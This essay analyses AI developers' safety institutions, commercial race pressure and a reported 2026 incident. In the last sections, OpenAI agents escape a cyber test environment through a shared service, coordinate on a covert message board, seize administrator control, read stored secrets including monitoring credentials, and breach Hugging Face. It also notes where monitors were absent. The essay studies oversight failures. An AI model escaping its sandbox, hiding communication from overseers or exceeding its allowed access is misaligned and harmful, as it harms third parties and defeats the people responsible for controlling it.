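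Safety staff did not break the deadlock. NASA's highest-ranking safety official, Bryan O'Connor, heard about a possible request for pictures and left the matter to the shuttle's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes this to the safety organisation's dependence on the programme it was supposed to check. The programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the managers they oversaw. One division chief at Johnson Space Center held roles for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to assess his own work in a pre-launch review he led. The commission on the Challenger accident had called for an independent safety office in 1986. NASA created a safety office but gave it no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that work still relied on other programmes for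 money.

The board's findings also include most of the other ways in which weakness spreads:

- Staff entered foam strikes in the main problem database only if someone had declared them anomalies, which hid the trend.
- At the review before the previous flight, officials had classified foam loss as an accepted risk. Managers who had taken part in that review would have had to contradict it to treat Columbia's damage as dangerous.
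- From 2001, NASA no longer required Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, only within its subsystems.
- NASA had replaced much direct inspection with reviews and metrics, and had cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. This is close to what Power describes.

Vaughan wrote most of the report's chapter on the parallels with Challenger, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But the emails, logs and budgets are evidence that anyone can weigh without accepting the theory.

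The board wanted an independent technical authority to be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on any exceptions. Its staff would have as much say as the programme's managers but no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to NASA, the board also recommended making pictures in orbit a standard requirement for every flight, so that engineers would not have to beg for them. It had no confidence that other fixes would work without organisational change, which it expected people inside NASA to resist.

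The board modelled this authority partly on the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that rockets are ready for US Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This is weak evidence at best that the verification helps, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The equivalent reform at OpenAI would let a body outside the research organisation decide on exceptions to the release policy, on which the Safety Advisory Group can now only advise.

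### Whether organisations can run such systems safely

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however good their staff are. He meant systems that are interactively complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. These systems are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. Farnam Street mentions a near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

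AI agents at work fit Perrow's description fairly well. They can combine tools in ways nobody planned and act faster than people can hold a meeting. In the incident of 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent long before staff stopped it. Release decisions fit Perrow's description less well, because a company can nearly always postpone a launch for a week to check the evidence.

Researchers studying "high-reliability organisations" replied that some groups run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, wrote that such groups treat small errors as signs of larger trouble, distrust simple explanations, and let the person who knows most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. But the researchers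 started with organisations that had good records, so they may have missed others that had the same habits and still had accidents.

The Columbia board thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA should have, but it also took from Perrow a warning against blind faith in redundant systems. Its best evidence for high-reliability theory was the US Navy's reactor programme, which had more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Sagan's view, after studying the control of American nuclear weapons, was closer to Perrow's. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the forces had been less successful than people knew, but more successful than anyone should have expected. He blamed the problems on "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

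AI developers meet some of the optimists' conditions. OpenAI has attacked its own containment and investigated harmless safeguard failures, both signs that it pays attention to small errors. It also halted training after the September incident, which showed that it was willing to interrupt work.

Developers have much less continuity than the Navy's reactor programme, whose director serves for at least eight years and whose staff document the reason for every technical requirement. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one year at a time, and the company's head of safety left in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. The technology also changes quickly. Navy engineers can learn from decades of operating similar reactors, but a developer's staff may have only weeks with a new model before they must say what it can do.

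Independence is the other condition that OpenAI mostly fails to meet. In the Navy's programmes, the people responsible for technical requirements are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. At OpenAI, the same leaders make the final decisions on both below board level. Anthropic's earlier policy, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, came somewhat closer to the Navy's arrangement. Continuity takes years to build and independence requires executives to give up some control, so more computing power and better monitoring will not supply either.

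### What the record should show if weakness spreads

If one weak institution weakens the others, their failures should cluster. For example, auditors who rely on the safety team's evidence should fail far more often when that team has already failed.

An investigator should also be able to date the first failure and trace its effects. A cluster of failures alone would not show that one caused the others, because a shared pressure could also make several institutions fail. The investigator has to ask whether the people who acted later would have done so properly if the missing evidence had reached them. If they had the evidence and still let the work continue, fixing the first failure would not have prevented the harm.

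The Columbia accident is mixed evidence that one weak institution weakens the others. The low classification of earlier foam strikes clearly influenced the managers who later dismissed the engineers' concern. But O'Connor knew that colleagues were discussing pictures and still deferred to those managers, so missing evidence does not fully explain his inaction. The board also traced much of the weakness to years of tight budgets and schedule pressure, which affected every part of the shuttle programme.

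Accident reports are also limited as evidence because their writers start with a disaster and work backwards, so they always find that every safeguard failed. A fairer test would include cases where the first institution failed but someone later in the process noticed the problem. If such cases are common, the institutions work more like separate barriers than links in a chain, and a developer can tolerate a weak one while fixing it. If they are rare, the developer should fix its weakest institution before adding another.

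## The case that commercial pressure weakens all of them together

The four institutions all belong to the same company, which competes with other frontier developers. An executive who fears that another company will release first can give testers less time, ask for looser wording in the release policy, narrow what auditors may examine and cut an incident investigation short. All four institutions then weaken because of the same commercial pressure, not because one has weakened another. People who hold this view doubt that a company gains much by repairing one institution while that pressure remains.

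The argument holds only if competition gives leaders a motive to weaken safeguards and they have enough control to do it. Staff could resist competitive pressure if their budgets and authority did not depend on the chief executive. Powerful executives without rivals could still be careless, but they would have less to gain from it.

### How one pressure acts on four safeguards

Suppose each of four independent safeguards misses 10% of hazards in calm periods and 30% when the company is racing a rival. The chance that all four miss a hazard then rises from 0.01% to 0.81% (0.3⁴) during a race, so tripling each safeguard's miss rate makes a joint miss 81 times as likely. If the company races half the time, the joint miss rate averages 0.41%. An outsider who knew only that each safeguard misses 20% of hazards on average, and assumed independence, would expect 0.16%.

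Repairing a single safeguard would still be worthwhile. During the race, returning one safeguard to a 10% miss rate would cut the joint miss rate from 0.81% to 0.27%. A repair would change little only if commercial pressure undid it or leaders could overrule all the institutions at once. If leaders overrule them in 5% of hazardous cases, the overall miss rate cannot fall below 5%, even with four perfect safeguards. The position therefore depends on how executives behave when safety is expensive.

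### What people inside the companies have written

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

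Some of the signatories run the institutions in question. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, includes OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen and its head of safety Saachi Jain. So the people who direct OpenAI's research and the person who oversees testing of the results have signed the same account of the pressure they work under. However, the letter is a poor guide to what ordinary employees think. A count quoted by Zvi, based on LinkedIn headcounts, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

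Jason Wolfe of OpenAI comes closest to the full position in an added comment, which says that competition by default rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the developers, thought the letter far too mild. He called human security measures futile once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, ending the race would give more time, but the four institutions would still be inadequate.

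Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He also refused to treat the breach of Hugging Face as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Similar incidents at companies with different policies and managers are some evidence of a common cause, although that cause could be the technology rather than the competition.

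Amodei's remedy has three steps. Anthropic would admit embedded assessors without waiting for anyone else, developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult and would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, named antitrust law as one obstacle.

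An executive who describes this pressure in public invites regulation, which makes the admission more credible, but he also has an interest in the form that regulation takes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit that applied to every developer would leave the leader in front, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Karpf concluded that the industry should not set its own pace.

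### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's criticism went further. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic as a researcher on pretraining, the first large stage of a model's training. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry and that neither company was acting responsibly. In posts that Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI did not grasp how much was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

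If Coxon described the companies accurately, this contrast is good evidence for a shared pressure, because Anthropic's more serious attitude had not led it to act differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon criticized both companies' safety work as unable to withstand the pressure, but did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

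Coxon's announcement claimed more than his own experience supports. In an interview in *Scoop* (Mills 2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his three years were at OpenAI. His resignation therefore reflects a prediction by someone who had watched the pressure build, and it does not identify a test that Anthropic shortened or a warning that it ignored.

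According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, supporters of faster development saw Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated effort to obtain regulations favouring the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and asked friends and people working on AI safety for advice afterwards. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

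### Whether one company could slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
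|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company is fast** | 4 | 1 |

Being fast beats being careful in both columns, so both companies are fast and get 1, when they could both have had 3 by being careful. A promise to be careful would not help, because each would gain by breaking it. They would need a government to punish whoever broke it, or a contract with penalties for doing so.

But executives who believe that a reckless project could kill everyone, including themselves, should not value winning so highly. If being fast while its rival is careful is worth 2 to a company instead of 4, the company does best to match a careful rival, as it still does with a fast one. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company mainly needs proof that the other is being careful, which is why Amodei treats verification by embedded assessors as the key to any agreement on pace. If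 the developers' leaders mean what they say about the danger, they are probably closer to this game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and their problem is easier to solve than that comparison suggests.

In both games, however, a company that is certain its rival will be fast should be fast too. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reasoned this way when he said that the United States cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Investors add to the pressure. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Quartz reported that Amodei, in an earlier essay, had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap".

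### Safety staff since 2023

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the most famous case of a board acting against a company's commercial interests. On 17 November, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

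This is less clear evidence of commerce defeating safety than it appears. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal, and according to OpenAI's summary of its findings, the board acted because of a breakdown of trust and not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis does show that employees and an investor could together overturn a decision that the board had the formal power to make. Later directors know this, and it may influence them when a safety decision would be expensive.

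The promise to the Superalignment team is better evidence because computing power can be counted. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune magazine, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it close to 20%. Both leaders left that month and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The same chips could train or run the products that paid for them, so giving them to the team left less computing power for those products.

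In a post of 28 May 2024, listed in the *‘Anthropic’ directory*, Leike wrote that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the Superalignment mission". His move complicates the argument from competition, because OpenAI lost a leading researcher to a rival that offered him better conditions for safety work. Competition for staff can therefore hurt a company that neglects that work.

The 2024 dispute was also about what former employees could say. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. A month later, 13 current and former AI workers, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed a letter asking developers not to retaliate against staff who speak out about safety. They also asked for an anonymous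 way to alert the public and regulators, and a "culture of open criticism" that would still protect trade secrets, according to the New York Post (2024). Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, drew attention to them, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then said that the company would not enforce them and would stop including them in severance agreements.

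Since January 2026, California has barred large developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophic harm, and has required those companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably have fallen outside it. He did not need it, since he rejects the label "whistleblower" and says he repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

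Owning shares can discourage employees from criticizing their company even when no contract forbids it. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Every employee with equity stands to lose money if a safety warning lowers the share price. The incentive does not silence everyone, since the same article reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

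OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and in August 2026 it denied dissolving its Preparedness team. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. The changes at OpenAI are consistent with steady pressure on safety staff. But companies that grow this fast reorganise constantly, and a dissolved team's work may continue under another name. The share of computing power and staff that each developer gives to safety each year would be much better evidence than a list of resignations, but no developer regularly publishes it.

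### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training or deployment of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, regardless of what competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and also judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The company promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

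Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to keep commitments that bound only Anthropic while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, which it believed would require regulation or an agreement.

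Another argument for the change is that a company that must stop whenever its safeguards fall short has a strong motive to conclude that they are good enough. If the pledge would have biased Anthropic's own tests in this way, a weaker promise with more honest reports could be safer, depending on who checks the reports.

Critics replied that a pledge to pause has value only when keeping it requires sacrifice, and that Anthropic had dropped the pledge just as this was becoming likely. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on publishing risk reports but was concerned that, without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic had already been accused of weakening the policy. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays the complaint that it had removed earlier commitments without openly acknowledging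 the changes, including a commitment to define the next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current one.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California law while keeping its scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real". A company can have good reasons for two texts, since a legal document creates liability and a voluntary one can be more ambitious. Either way, auditors need to know which one to compare with the company's conduct.

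Version 3.0 is the clearest evidence for this position in any written policy. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, gave up a safeguard and named its rivals as the reason. But this evidence covers only one of the four institutions. It would support the broader claim if Anthropic's testing, audits and incident work had weakened in the same months, but in September the company moved to strengthen its audits by committing to embedded assessors.

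Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would now stop if the people with most to lose from stopping changed their minds about safety, whereas the old pledge required it to stop if it failed to meet a written standard.

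### Who sits above the managers

A board could relieve the commercial pressure on the other institutions, provided its members are not under the same pressure. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that sells OpenAI's products. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the company, so the money it can give away depends largely on the company's commercial success.

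The memorandum that OpenAI signed that month with California's attorney general permits most of this overlap but limits its effects. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee keeps its power to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its safety information.

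On paper, this is a direct answer to the argument from commercial pressure. In practice, the directors must first recognise that a question concerns safety, and a decision about a launch date or a computing budget may reach them as ordinary business. The other members of Kolter's committee sat on both boards when the memorandum took effect, so they were supposed to weigh shareholders' interests in some discussions but ignore them when the subject was safety. People can do this, as judges and trustees do, but separate directors for each board would not have to.

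Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought expertise to OpenAI's board-level oversight. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later worked on safety testing for the US government. Managers would find it hard to reassure him with a weak test report. His appointment separates the foundation from the company only to the extent that he stays off the company's board, and it does not change the foundation's financial stake in the company.

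A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, yet the company dropped its pledge to pause. The trustees may have agreed with management that a lone pause would do more harm than good. If so, competition can change a company's policy even when its overseers have nothing to gain from sales. Separate boards would then address greed but not the belief that a less careful rival will win.

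### The reply that companies have reason enough to be careful

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, hold that companies have enough reason to manage safety themselves. A developer whose agents break into another business can lose customers and face lawsuits, and its own staff and property are also at risk. On this view, careless developers lose out to rivals, and an outside limit on the pace of development would mostly delay useful products and help competitors abroad.

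The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the same day that Zuckerberg said rival developers' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The two men may disagree more about the size of the danger than about incentives. If the worst plausible accident is a costly breach, ordinary commercial motives might be enough to prevent most accidents.

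Those motives are weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion for society but only $100 million for the company's owners. The owners would therefore have a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million on removing the risk, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but also wants regulation. Zvi agrees that liability is not enough, and quotes Amodei's remark that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

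Amodei still believes that competition can raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Altman responded to Amodei's September essay by promising to match Anthropic's embedded assessors, which fits this account. Zvi objects that a company that leads to set an example also speeds up its competitors, and that even the highest standard in this race is still far too low. The recruiting story also comes from Amodei, whose own strategy it supports.

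OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, which counts against the claim that competition always overrides caution. Anthropic had already given up its pledge, so a company can stop without a written promise to do so. But both companies acted after their models had got into other organisations' systems, when customers, journalists and politicians were watching. Pausing also put each company at less of a competitive disadvantage because its main rival was pausing too. The pauses therefore show that leaders will slow down when an accident makes rushing bad for business, but they are much weaker evidence of what those leaders would do if only their own safety staff were worried.

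### Decisions that would settle it

The best evidence against the position would be a safety decision that hurt a company commercially, and that it took without public pressure while its rivals carried on as before. The evidence would be stronger if the company had followed a rule or a safety team's advice against the wishes of its commercial managers. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. To test this, an outsider would need the date of each decision, an estimate of the revenue or lead it gave up, and the internal record of who argued for what.

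Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos model may be a case of a developer showing restraint at a commercial cost without outside pressure. In April 2026 the company revealed that the model, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Outsiders had not known about this ability, so they could not have demanded restraint over it. Holding the model back must have cost Anthropic some sales, but the announcement also brought it attention and influence in Washington, so it is hard to judge whether the company lost out overall.

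Anthropic also refused to let the US Department of War use its models without restriction for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and went to court over it. Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) reports the refusal while accusing the company of profiting "at maximum commercial speed" from a technology whose harms its own chief executive predicts. The refusal put government business at risk, so revenue is not all that guides Anthropic's leaders. But it concerned what a customer could do with a finished model, so it is weak evidence of whether they would give testers another month. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is more relevant, but it came at a time of intense public scrutiny.

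Evidence for this position would come from timing. If a company regularly shortened tests, loosened thresholds and assigned lower incident grades together after a rival's launch, shared pressure would be the natural explanation. If one failure caused the next, the weakening would instead begin in one institution and reach the others later. Companies already hold the records needed to check this, including how many days each safety team had with a model before its release.

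OpenAI's new monitoring is already a test of this argument. If the company keeps paying the extra computing costs when public attention has moved on and a competitor is about to launch a better model, one repaired institution will have survived the commercial pressure that supposedly weakens them all.

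## Do warnings reach the people who can act? The Hugging Face breach

At least three times in the seven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff or alarms detected part of what the agents were doing. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed. The breach is therefore a good test of whether a warning inside a developer reaches someone able and willing to stop the work.

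The fullest account of the breach is the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI was describing its own conduct and had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Still, the technical report gives dates and times for most events, and several of its admissions are credible because they embarrass the company.

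The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some. The agents got out of their test environment by exploiting flaws in a software service it shared with other work, then used login credentials that people had left exposed online. They also used the service as what OpenAI calls a message board, leaving notes for one another.

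| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the shared service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message for other agents |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | An alarm leads responders to the message board, and on-call staff let the test continue |
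| 5 July | After the service crashes, responders open a security incident |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off, and OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

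### Late May: one team sees agents on the internet

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told, whether it could have stopped the work, or what it did next.

Journalists have drawn opposite conclusions about what OpenAI knew. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew in late May that its models were using a flaw to reach the internet. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. In OpenAI's own account, which falls between the two, one team had seen part of the problem, but there is no sign that anyone with authority over the whole research environment heard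 about it.

A pause then would have come 46 days before the breach, and it might have changed the model as well as the test. OpenAI trained the research model partly while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply, although the overall rate had stayed about level. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of a task. If staff had paused in May, they could have corrected this before the model went through more weeks of training. The correction might not have eliminated unauthorised communication, because OpenAI believes that agents first learned to communicate from training with an approved teamwork tool.

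### 27 June: on-call staff let the test run

The second warning reached people whose job was to respond to it. A security monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. They worked out that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

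OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and does not say who received it. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to break into things, so staff could easily have taken an alarm about a break-in as a sign that the test was working. To see the danger, someone had to ask whether the agents were attacking their assigned targets or the equipment around them, and the responders' own findings suggested they were attacking the equipment.

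Staff also seem to have missed how far the agents had got. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the evening before, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented more than a week of activity and given staff a strong reason to inspect the service. It would not have prevented the breach on its own, because another run with the same model could have started the next day. The bigger problem was that staff apparently did not pass the finding on. Stopping a frontier model's test would probably have required an explanation to someone senior, whereas OpenAI has described no such requirement for letting it continue.

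### 5 to 7 July: repairs and a restart

The third warning came when the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigating on 5 July found unauthorised accounts and other changes showing that agents had taken it over. This time they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known holes closed, and told its developer about the flaw on 6 July. The security work was quick and competent. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed.

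Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when the repairs took place. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, so the information was already inside the part of the company that those leaders ran.

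"Not apparent" could mean that nobody told the leaders, that the facts were in a file they did not read, or that they read them and thought them unimportant. If nobody told them, OpenAI needs a duty to report upwards. If they misjudged what they read, it needs people who know how models behave to help assess the facts. OpenAI's plan to bring alignment, safety and security staff into the same incidents suggests that it sees misjudgment as a problem. In July the responders treated the takeover as a software flaw and fixed the software, but the agents that had gone looking for the flaw went back to work with the same model and the same kind of task.

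The restart was probably the easiest decision before the breach to make differently. If OpenAI had kept its cyber evaluations off for one more week, no agent would have been taking ExploitGym on 11 July, and the breach could not have happened as it did. Agents doing other work might still have caused trouble, as some had in May, when they used exposed credentials to create files and programs on Hugging Face's site. But delaying a test by a week seems a minor inconvenience after agents had seized part of the test environment. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or whether anyone argued against it.

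### 11 to 21 July: Hugging Face finds out first

OpenAI reports no alarm between the restart and the end of the breach. Over about two and a half days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's responders had known for twelve days that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken over an internal service. Yet OpenAI does not mention anyone asking whether the attacker might be one of its own models after reading Hugging Face's announcement. The harm to Hugging Face had ended by then, but asking could have protected OpenAI, because its agents were still running.

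At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised another alarm. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained control of part of the company's cloud systems. The time people took to decide and act after the alarm made the damage worse.

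On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

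Stopping the model everywhere took longer. Even a team with full authority to stop a model needs to know where every copy is running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that the earlier search had missed.

### Why nothing else stopped the agents

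OpenAI never intended to release the main model, and a planned release is what usually prompts a safety review under its release policy. Near its end, the technical report mentions the Safety Advisory Group (the committee of managers that advises on releases) and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says its safety governance has reviewed the repairs, but does not say whether either body heard about the warnings of May, June or early July.

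The testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI's customers also get other protections. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that models with the instructions and tools that come with its products tried to compromise systems outside the task less than a hundredth as often as models without them. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

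Recording those actions and alerting a person would not have spoiled the measurement, though blocking them might have. The need for an accurate score therefore does not explain why nobody was watching.

OpenAI had for some time used AI systems to read its models' written reasoning and look for signs of deception or rule-breaking. It had concentrated these monitors on the models its staff used for coding, and much less on training and tests. This may have seemed sensible when the main worry was an agent with access to the company's own code, and everyone believed that tests took place in a closed environment. But it meant the monitors were mostly absent where OpenAI had deliberately removed other protections.

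The test's makers had also said they suspected that some of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with long time limits and no legitimate solution looked for other ways to succeed. Nobody could have predicted the breach from the makers' suspicion alone, but a tester who took it seriously could have removed the doubtful tasks or shortened their time limits. OpenAI does not say whether anyone considered either step beforehand.

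An audit might have found the weakness in the shared service before the agents did. OpenAI says it already had programmes to test the security of its research systems, but it reports no earlier finding about this route out. Outside investigators became involved only after the breach.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the report covers the technical lessons, and that it is "separately continuing to review" how it responds to such incidents in training and testing. It therefore leaves the most important questions, who let the work continue and why, to a review it had not finished.

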